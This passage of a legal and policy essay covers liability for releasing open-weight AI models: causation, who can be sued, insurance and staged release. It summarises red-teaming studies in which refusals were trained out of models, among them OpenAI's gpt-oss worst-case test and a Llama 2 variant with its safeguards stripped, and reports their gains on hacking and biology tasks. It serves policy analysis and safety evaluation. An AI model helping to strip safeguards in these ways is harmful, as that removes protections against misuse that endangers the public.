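They then applied the method to two threats as of early 2024. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this. They rated the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people without technical skill could then use the tuned model on a laptop.

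*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, July 2024), a US government report that drew on 332 public comments, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government keep monitoring open models and, in particular, measure how long they take to match closed ones. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model.

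### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public attempt by a developer to measure marginal risk before a release. This OpenAI study examined how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, assuming the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

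They first rewarded a copy of the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with mistakes that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

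They compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. On biology, they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
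| Written answers on creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Fixing problems in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not tested |

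Retraining helped much more with biology than with hacking. The hacking model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. Making that many attempts on a live network would be risky for a criminal trying to stay unnoticed.

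They concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group found that the retrained model remained below the company's "High" threshold in both fields, and OpenAI published the weights. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

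The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models in the same way. However, their training sets were small and their software tools simple, so an attacker might have got more out of the model than they did. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the set of existing models keeps changing and that OpenAI decided without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

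Wallace and colleagues recognised the first problem themselves. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the small increases can add up to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted all at once. They therefore advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

### How far open models trail in 2026

Several groups now publish the measurement NTIA asked for. CAISI (2026), the US testing body, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in five fields. AISI, its British counterpart, covers hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a general index of ability.

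| Open model | Field | How far behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days when its weights came out | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days when its weights came out | Raschka |

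How far an open model lags behind closed ones depends a good deal on the test. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro is about two months behind. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it level with a closed model released five months earlier. An expert witness could therefore defend a lag of two, five or eight months for the same model.

CAISI's estimate comes from a statistical model first used for school exams. It gives each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that

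probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

Results from different tests can be put on one scale. On CAISI's version, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. A lag of a few months can therefore correspond to a large difference in what an attacker can do.

Open models have nevertheless become much better at hacking since 2024. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that on three new simulated networks with stronger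 security, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model from June.

A more expensive model of equal ability may not be a substitute for a cheap one, because a criminal with little money can try the cheap one many more times. One long attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

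### Harm outside the laboratory

The best evidence of actual harm concerns sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) explains that offenders prefer them because they run offline, where nobody moderates their use. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) links partly or fully open models to a major surge in such material online. Rishi Bommasani, who helped devise the six-step method, told Tech Brew (2024) that evidence of marginal risk already existed for abuse imagery. He was less sure about voice-cloning scams, because it was unclear how well existing defences would work against them.

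For hacking, most of the evidence still comes from tests. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the delay between the publication of a Firefox security fix and its arrival on users' computers. During that delay, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a controlled test.

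*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws disclosed that month, as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a list of flaws does not show who exploited them or with which model. Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for hacking no longer describes what open models can do, but the models' improvement does not prove that one of them caused a particular attack.

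### From added risk to proof

An American court would ask whether Alder's carelessness more likely than not made the difference. If the only evidence is statistical, a simple formula connects that standard to marginal risk:

probability that the release caused the attack = (risk with the release − risk without it) ÷ risk with the release

Suppose, as before, that the risk with Alder's release is 10 in 10,000. If criminals would otherwise have had only hosted models, with a risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability that the release caused the harm is 90%, and the patient should succeed on this point. If they would have had a somewhat weaker open model, with a risk of 6 in 10,000, the probability falls to 40% and the patient loses. If an equally good open model was available, the probability is zero.

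The release therefore has to more than double the risk. American courts have used this test in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected claims over a morning-sickness drug because the families could not show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The formula assumes that the release prevented no attacks, which may be wrong if hospitals also use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

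Specific evidence about the criminal can override the averages. If police found records showing that the criminal had failed with two other open models before succeeding with Alder's, the patient would have a strong case even if experts rated all three about equal. Another model counts as a substitute only if this criminal could have obtained it, afforded it and made it work. The provider of a hosted model might have refused or reported the criminal, although it may struggle to distinguish an attacker looking for flaws from a security researcher doing the same.

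Timing can help the patient. If no comparable open model appeared until five months after the attack, Alder could argue only that the criminal might have attacked later, and by then the patient might have left hospital. But open models can overtake one another faster than they catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking in June 2026, and Kimi K3 beat it in tests the following month. A claimant who relies on the absence of comparable open models may therefore be able to clearly attribute an attack to Alder only if it happened within weeks of the release.

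### When the evidence is on the criminal's computer

All of this assumes that the patient can show which model the criminal used. Alder has no logs from private copies, so any records are on the criminal's computer. The hospital has only what the criminal left on its network, and malicious code is rarely reliable evidence of which model wrote it. If the criminal rented computing power, the company that supplied it may have billing records, but not necessarily the conversations with the model.

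If police seize the computer, identifying the model becomes much easier. An exact copy of a published file has the same digital fingerprint as the original, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Fine-tuning changes that code but usually leaves most of the weights close to their original values, so an expert can compare the altered file with possible parent models. Without the file, an expert who can still send requests to the model can check whether it shares unusual answers with a known model. This evidence is weaker because models trained on similar text, or on each other's answers, can resemble one another. Download sites also list a model's parents, but they often rely on what the uploader declared.

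Casper and colleagues treat provenance, the history of where a model came from, as an unsolved technical problem. They note that open models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable.

A derivative may also be built from several models. Suppose the criminal used a blend of Alder's model and one from another company, Cedar. Proving that the blend contains Alder's weights does not show that the hacking ability came from them. An expert could test both original models and the blend on the same simulated attack. If Alder's model succeeds and Cedar's fails, Alder's weights probably supplied the ability. If only the blend succeeds, both contributions were necessary, and both companies' releases are factual causes of the attack.

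If both originals succeed, Alder and Cedar can each argue that the other's model would have been enough. Courts have a better answer to this argument than to one about a substitute the criminal never used. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a railway's fire merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. The court let a jury hold the railway liable if its fire was a substantial factor, even though the other fire might have done the same damage alone. Alder's and Cedar's weights both went into the criminal's model, much as both fires reached the property, whereas a rival model that the criminal never downloaded played no part in the harm.

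### Should Alder have to disprove causation?

Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof when a defendant's wrong has deprived the claimant of evidence. In a case the California Supreme Court decided in 1970, a father and son had drowned in a motel pool. The motel had provided neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one, and nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness.

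The patient could argue that Alder's release also removed a source of evidence, since a hosted service would have kept records. The comparison has some appeal but is not very strong, because the motel had broken a specific safety law, while no general American law requires developers to keep a model where they can record how people use it.

The EU's product liability directive goes further. A court must presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption. The presumption would help a patient who knows that the criminal used Alder's model but cannot explain how a defect in it led to the injury. It helps much less if nobody knows which model the criminal used, because the patient must still show that a link to Alder's product is likely.

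A legislature could design a narrower rule for open models. Once the patient showed that the criminal probably used a version of Alder's model, Alder would have to prove that an equally useful substitute was available that day. Alder is better able to meet this burden than the patient because it could have run a comparison like OpenAI's before release. The rule would not make Alder liable for every attack involving an unknown model. But Alder could still avoid liability by pointing to a rival's release, however careless.

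### If every developer blames the others

Suppose five companies carelessly publish equally dangerous models. The risk of the $5 billion disaster is 10 in 10,000 with all five available and would be 1 in 10,000 with none, so the five releases together add $4.5 million to the expected loss. But removing any one model would leave the risk at 10 in 10,000, because criminals would use one of the other four. Under the formula, each company's added risk is therefore zero.

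Courts have dealt with parts of this problem before. In a 1948 California Supreme Court case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and one of them had hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court required each hunter to prove that it was not his. The patient might use this rule if investigators had narrowed the attack to Alder's model or Cedar's and both companies had been careless. The rule works badly with dozens of candidates, because the claimant usually has to sue everyone who might have caused the injury.

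In 1980 the same court went further and adopted market-share liability. Many companies had made DES, a drug doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters later developed cancer. Because the companies had used the same formula and so many years had passed, few daughters could prove which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

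Any of those companies could also have argued that, without its pills, the mother would have taken a rival's. Market-share liability disregards that argument, which makes it appealing for open models, but it depends on the products being nearly interchangeable, and open models are not. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The market would also be hard to measure, because most downloads are for honest use and a count of stripped copies would include many that nobody used for crime.

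In 2001, New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers, partly because guns differ and their makers had marketed them in different ways. Most American courts have been reluctant to extend the rule beyond DES. But in 2005, Wisconsin's supreme court let a boy poisoned by lead paint sue several pigment makers, even though their pigments were not chemically identical. An American judge is more likely to follow New York, because AI models differ in ability and developers differ in the care they take.

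In a 2025 climate case, a German appeals court accepted that a large emitter of greenhouse gases could, in principle, owe a share of the cost of protecting a house in Peru from flooding. It dismissed the claim because the risk to that house was too small. The comparison with open models is limited, because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the total, while a fifth equally capable model may add almost no danger once four are available.

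A more promising idea comes from an English case about aircraft that Iraq had seized from Kuwait. In 2002 Lord Nicholls wrote that a wrongdoer's liability does not shrink because somebody else would probably have wronged the claimant instead. The case concerned the wrongful taking of property, so it does not bind a court deciding a negligence claim, least of all in America. The principle would stop Alder from arguing that Cedar's carelessly released model would have led to the same harm, but Alder could still make that argument about an ordinary hacking tool or a model released with reasonable care.

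That seems fairer than treating every substitute alike. If any substitute is a defence, Alder could be liable for an attack in February but not for an identical one in April, only because Cedar carelessly published a similar model in March. Cedar would have the same defence from the day it published, so lawyers might advise a cautious company to let a rival publish first.

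## Who can be found and made to pay

Suppose the patient proves carelessness and causation, and a court decides who is liable for the hospital attack. The patient must still find one of those people, bring them to court and collect money from them.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues identified this problem early, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). They asked 17 people to pose as terrorists and seek help from Meta's Llama 2 in obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. Meta's own version almost always refused. A version nicknamed "Spicy", whose makers had removed the refusals for about $200, nearly always tried to help. Nobody got a complete plan in the one to three hours allowed. The experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it is weak evidence of marginal risk.

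Gopal and colleagues' legal argument has lasted better. At the time, a draft of the EU's AI Act seemed to make developers who released their models liable for foreseeable harm. They still thought a developer would probably owe nothing if a terrorist caused a pandemic with a Spicy version of its model. Whoever had tuned and published that version would be liable, and nobody would know who that was. That prediction was too confident, since the final Act doesn't deal with compensation and an American negligence claim against the developer might still succeed. But it accurately describes what happens if liability passes entirely to the modifier.

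| Defendant | Can the victim find them? | Main legal obstacle | Can they pay a large claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous modifier | Seldom | There is nobody to sue | Probably not |
| Small deployer | Yes | Showing that it was careless or sold a defective product | No |
| Repository | Yes | Immunity for what users post | Perhaps |
| Cloud provider | Yes, if the culprit rented computers | It rarely knows what customers are doing | Usually |
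| Foreign developer with no local assets | Yes | Jurisdiction, delivery of the lawsuit, enforcement | Perhaps, but a court may be unable to make it |
| Releasing developer with local assets | Yes | Proving carelessness and causation | Depends on the company |

### Modifiers and deployers

The stranger who stripped Alder's model probably had an account on a download site. In the United States, the patient can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the site to hand over its records. The records may lead to a real person, or only to a throwaway email address and a service that hides the user's location. The time limit for suing usually keeps running during the search. If the stranger turns out to be a student with little money, the patient will collect very little even after winning the case.

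Alder can also have a problem if the person who modified its model can't be found. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which draws partly on English law, considers a developer whose defence is that a user tricked the model into dropping its refusals. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that the user did it, and possibly that its own safeguards were good enough. American states differ on this, and some let a jury assign part of the blame to an unidentified person, which reduces what Alder owes if each defendant pays only for its own share.

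A deployer is much easier to find, because it has customers and an address. But a small one may have few assets, and if it is a limited company, its owners are not normally personally liable. It may also have agreed to cover its suppliers' losses. The Future of Life Institute, which is behind the ARCH Act, complains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that leading developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms. The bill would void such clauses for claims brought under it. With open weights, the usual clause is a licence term disclaiming all responsibility, which binds the deployer at most, and not an injured patient who never saw it.

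### Repositories and cloud providers

A site that hosts stripped models is easy to find and can remove them. In the United States its main protection is Section 230, which keeps websites from being treated as the publisher of other people's information. In 2019 Wisconsin's supreme court applied it to a site for gun advertisements. A man under a court order not to own guns had bought one from a seller he found there, then killed his wife and two other people. The court dismissed the claim against the site even though the wife's family argued that the site's design made illegal sales easy.

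A repository would argue that a file of weights is also information provided by someone else. The patient could cite a 2020 California case about a laptop battery that another company sold through Amazon's site and that burned the buyer. The appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, and that Section 230 did not protect it because the claim concerned its part in selling the product. Repositories fall between the two cases. They rarely sell the weights or handle payment for them, so the gun case seems closer, but a repository that runs the model for visitors has a weaker claim to immunity. The Future of Life Institute (2024) has asked Congress to clarify Section 230.

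European law protects hosts less than American law does. A host in Europe can lose its immunity if it knows that content is illegal and does not act quickly, so a specific complaint about a model stripped of its safeguards matters more there.

Cloud providers have the money to pay damages, but they usually know little about what their customers do. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub by letting the group use their services. The plaintiffs sued under an anti-terrorism law, but the Court relied on general principles about helping wrongdoers and found that offering the same service to everybody was not enough to make the companies liable. A company that merely rents computers to the hospital's attacker could make the same argument.

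Some cloud companies also offer open models as a ready-made service. They can filter requests and suspend accounts, so they have much of the continuing control over those copies that Alder gave up. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks that leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. That seems right for these services, but it does not help the patient if the attacker ran the model at home.

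### Developers abroad

If the model instead came from a Chinese company with no American office, staff or bank account, the patient would know who released it but would face three further obstacles.

An American court must first have jurisdiction, the power to hear a case against the defendant. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that a New Jersey man whose hand was maimed by a British-made machine could not sue its maker in New Jersey, because the maker had not directed its business at that state. A developer that posts weights on a public website for anyone in the world to download would argue that it has not directed its business at any particular state either. That argument is weaker if the developer also sells hosted access to customers in the patient's state.

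The next step is service of process, the formal delivery of the lawsuit. China belongs to a treaty on serving papers abroad but refuses delivery by post, so the papers must go through its justice ministry, which can take a year or more. Some American judges have allowed email instead, and others have refused.

Even a patient who wins must then collect. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments, but no treaty requires them to.

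These obstacles are serious but can sometimes be overcome. In 2009 American homeowners began suing Taishan, a Chinese maker of plasterboard that gave off corrosive gas. Taishan ignored the first lawsuits, then contested jurisdiction, and in 2014 failed to appear for questioning about its assets. A federal judge barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings. It settled for $248 million about ten years after the first suits. The homeowners had leverage because Taishan's corporate group wanted access to the American market, whereas a developer that only gives weights away has less to lose from such a ban.

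The EU's product liability directive partly avoids the problem by letting victims claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative when the manufacturer is outside the EU. But when a hobbyist downloads weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer or representative.

The difficulty of suing abroad also makes domestic companies likelier targets for lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese start-up's AI product that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If the product had injured an American, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame.

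### A worked case

A second invented disaster shows how much the choice of rule matters. A stranger strips the safeguards out of Alder's model and posts the result as a medical assistant. Dogwood, a small company, builds it into an app without testing it. Two years after Alder released the weights, the app recommends lethal drug combinations for several weeks, causing 120 deaths and a total loss of $200 million.

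A jury finds all three careless and assigns 20% of the responsibility to Alder, 70% to the stranger and 10% to Dogwood. Nobody identifies the stranger. Dogwood owes $20 million but has only $5 million, including any insurance. Alder can pay whatever it owes, and its model is large enough to fall under the ARCH Act.

| Rule | Alder pays | Dogwood pays | Victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the modifier and deployer are liable, each for its own share | Nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
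| Alder is also liable for its own share | $40 million | $5 million | $45 million |
| Joint and several liability | $195 million | $5 million | $200 million |
| ARCH Act | $200 million | Nothing under the Act | $200 million |

If the families split the money evenly, each would get about $42,000 under the first rule and about $1.7 million under either of the last two. If liability follows control over use, the stranger and Dogwood owe 80% of the loss, but together they can pay only a fortieth of it.

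What real families could recover from Alder would vary by state. Many states impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the blame passes a threshold, often half, and in those states Alder would pay only its one-fifth share, $40 million. In California it would owe all of the economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of damages for things like grief. If the $200 million loss were split evenly between the two kinds, Alder would owe $100 million plus a fifth of the other $100 million, or $120 million.

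The ARCH Act has a sharper cutoff. It would not apply if 50 people had died, fewer than 500 had been injured, no infrastructure had been disrupted, and property damage was less than $1 billion, unless Alder's models had caused enough other deaths in the same twelve months to bring the total to 100. If the Act did not apply, the families would have to rely on one of the other rules.

### What insurers will cover

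Dogwood's $5 million might have been larger if it could count on its insurance. General liability policies used to have no terms on AI, so insurers often ended up covering it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI". In January 2026 the organisation that drafts most of the standard American forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another, described in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), removes cover for injuries and damage from a company's products and completed work, which is the cover Dogwood would need.

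Insurers are understandably cautious, because one faulty model can produce thousands of similar claims at once. In July it was unclear how many would adopt the exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most of the businesses affected had not checked their cover. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

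Large developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance had also not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

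So the victims may depend on Alder's own assets. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) could easily survive it. Start-ups such as Mistral, which publishes open models, would probably go bankrupt, and victims would get only part of what they were owed. Trout's company figures date from mid-2025, and some are badly out of date. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but by June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) was discussing an IPO at more than $1 trillion.

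A $200 million claim is much smaller, and most of these companies could probably pay it. Bankruptcy is a greater risk when a disaster causes billions of dollars in damage. Injured people are then usually paid after lenders who hold security over the company's property. An open developer may also have less to sell than a hosted one, since nobody will pay much for weights that anyone can download free.

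### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Gopal and colleagues would require developers to carry insurance before releasing weights, and would make releasing without it a serious crime. The developer would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes above a set threshold of deaths or damage, whoever caused them. Insurance would add no cost for a model that could not plausibly contribute to a catastrophe but would be expensive for a dangerous one, though the developer could lower the premium by paying for thorough testing.

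Requiring insurance at release makes use of the developer's control before the developer gives it up. Insurers of hosted models can require monitoring and fixes during the policy, but an insurer of released weights has to get its conditions met before release. Many professional liability policies cover only claims made while they are in force, so an insurer could refuse to renew a year after release and leave later victims without insurance to claim against. A useful mandate would make the developer buy cover at release for the whole period in which people could sue. The ARCH Act allows claims years after release but does not require any insurance.

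Insurers would struggle to price the cover because they have few past losses to study, and attackers may learn to get more out of a model after its release. Trout therefore favours compulsory cover only for catastrophes, ideally from a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, who would have good reason to check one another's safety. Trout would not let a company satisfy the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary, an arrangement OpenAI has considered.

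*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and share the cost of safety research. Trout and Dattani both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger insurance market. If most of a mutual's members sold hosted models, they would be setting insurance terms for rivals that give models away, and could make open release too expensive for reasons unrelated to safety.

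Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, use American nuclear insurance as a model for covering larger losses. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Losses from the disaster in the worked case would fall within the first layer. The nuclear scheme is a good model for sharing huge losses but less useful for preventing them, because a regulator can shut down a reactor but not a model whose weights have been openly released.

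None of these schemes helps the victims if the law holds developers liable only for carelessness and the developer was careful, but a compensation fund could. In Britain, motor insurers pay for a body that compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers, who pose a problem very similar to that of people who modify a model anonymously. The EU's product liability directive also lets member states set up funds for victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money.

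In the worked case, Alder could pay its own $40 million, Dogwood its $5 million, and a fund the remaining $155 million. The families would be paid in full without Alder paying for the stranger. However, a flat levy charges careful and careless developers the same. A legislature could reduce this problem by varying the levy with a model's test results and letting the fund recover its money from any careless developer.

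### Should Alder pay for a stranger's crime?

Under joint and several liability, Alder pays almost five times its share. It has a legal right to recover the excess, but only from Dogwood, which has nothing left, and from a stranger nobody can find. The unfairness seems worse when the stranger is a criminal, as in the hospital attack.

But if Alder's carelessness was a necessary cause, all 120 people would have lived had it taken care, so its 20% share does not mean it caused only 24 of the deaths. Somebody has to bear the missing stranger's share, and it is hard to see why it should be the families, who did nothing wrong. Under a similar rule in the Restatement, a defendant at fault for failing to protect someone from a particular deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Otherwise a hotel that gave a burglar a key could shift most of the damages to the burglar.

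This reasoning depends on Alder having been careless. Under the ARCH Act, Alder would owe the same $200 million even if it had done everything a reasonable developer could. The argument for making it pay would then be that it chose to take the risk and can spread the cost better than the families can. But a fund could spread the cost more widely, so it seems fairer to hold careless developers jointly liable and use a fund for the remaining cases than to put every loss on Alder.

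Some legislators would instead limit developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If the bill covered the deaths in the worked case and Alder had been careless but not reckless, Alder would pay nothing and the families would share Dogwood's $5 million.

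### Would releases move abroad?

Alder could not escape liability by moving its headquarters. American courts usually look at where the injury happened and whether the company did business there, and a company with American customers and data centres has plenty of assets a court could seize. Such companies would probably publish fewer weights, while foreign developers without American assets would keep releasing theirs. Criminals would then use the foreign models, which are already close to the best, and victims could again collect only from Dogwood's $5 million.

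This is a good argument against very heavy liability, but its strength depends on how many releases the law would deter, and there is little evidence on that. Given the business reasons for publishing weights, Meta or Nvidia might reasonably accept a small chance of a $200 million bill, though a start-up might not.

Governments can also make foreign developers contribute. They could require any developer that sells hosted access in the country to insure its open models and name a local agent who can receive lawsuits. That would cover the many Chinese companies that publish weights and sell access to them. It would not cover a developer that sells nothing in the country. Export controls would not help either, since they restrict what leaves a country.

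In a statement to the Senate, Arnold warned that if Congress penalised companies for letting their weights be stolen but did not restrict publishing them, some companies might publish their weights to avoid the penalty. Gopal and colleagues would close this gap by applying the same liability whether the developer published the weights, leaked them by accident or failed to prevent their theft.

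## Staged and conditional release

Once other people have copies of Alder's weights, a court can compensate anyone those people harm, but it cannot get the copies back. Some proposals therefore focus on the period before open release, when Alder can still decide to withhold the weights. Under staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and checks for problems between them. Under conditional release, it publishes the weights only if the model passes stated tests or the recipients accept stated terms. Either approach would also make a jury's job easier, because it is easier to establish whether Alder ran a particular test than whether it was careful in general.

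### From internal use to full publication

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue for a middle path between open and closed models. Researchers had already described several steps along that path. Toh and Jain credit Solaiman, who in 2023 set out release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. For Alder, the main steps would be these:

| Step | Who can use the model | What Alder can learn | What can go wrong |
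|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Faults that appear in testing and daily work | A small staff will miss things; somebody may steal the weights |
| Hosted access | Customers, through an app or interface | How large numbers of people use and misuse the model | Filters hide what an unprotected copy would do |
| Vetted researchers | Outside experts whom Alder chooses | Weaknesses its staff missed | An expert who receives the weights may leak them |
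| Gated download | People who register and accept terms | Who took the first copies | Recipients can break the terms and pass copies on |
| Full publication | Anyone | Whatever people choose to report | Alder cannot go back |

Alder can reverse the first two steps at any time. It can reverse the third only if the researchers work on Alder's computers. It loses most of its control at the fourth, the gated download, even though this sounds much safer than full publication. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on an online forum. Alder could put a different hidden mark in each recipient's copy, which might identify who leaked it but would not bring the copy back.

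OpenAI made the best-known attempt at staged release in 2019. Its GPT-2 model could continue a text in fairly convincing prose, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million weights in February, larger versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, it let selected researchers study the larger versions. These researchers found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

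OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 had few downsides and produced some useful research. It is weak evidence that staging would work for a dangerous model, because GPT-2 probably couldn't have done much harm anyway. OpenAI could also delay the larger versions but couldn't recall the ones it had already released. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two computer scientists published their own replica, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

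Later guidance assigns measures to others besides the developer. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024, lists fifteen measures, including staged release. To curb fake sexual images, for example, developers can screen their training data, modifiers can add filters, download sites can remove models tailored to making them, and app builders can let users report abuse. Partnership on AI also passes on a suggestion that developers should hold open models to a higher standard than closed ones before release, since developers can do much less about open models afterwards.

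### Letting regulators set the tiers

Toh and Jain would have regulators, rather than developers, decide how widely each model may circulate. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM), published in autumn 2026, has three tiers:

1. AI for Learning covers deliberately limited models for students and the public. Developers may publish the weights, and users can stay anonymous.
2. AI for Exploration covers more capable models for researchers and businesses. The weaker ones might have open weights under a restrictive licence, while the stronger ones would require registration, identity checks and monitoring.
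3. Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations could use them, through access that the provider records and can revoke, and nobody could download the weights publicly.

A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the field it works in, and its intended use and proven safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, use and safety)

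Suppose Alder offers its hacking model as a study aid for computing students. The intended use suggests the first tier, but if tests of dangerous abilities place it in the third, Alder can't publish it. A developer therefore can't lower a model's tier by describing it modestly.

The autonomy rating suits finished products better than weights. It ranges from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it runs. Whoever downloads an open model decides which tools to connect to it, so a regulator would have to rate the most autonomous system anyone might build from the weights, which is much harder than rating Alder's own product.

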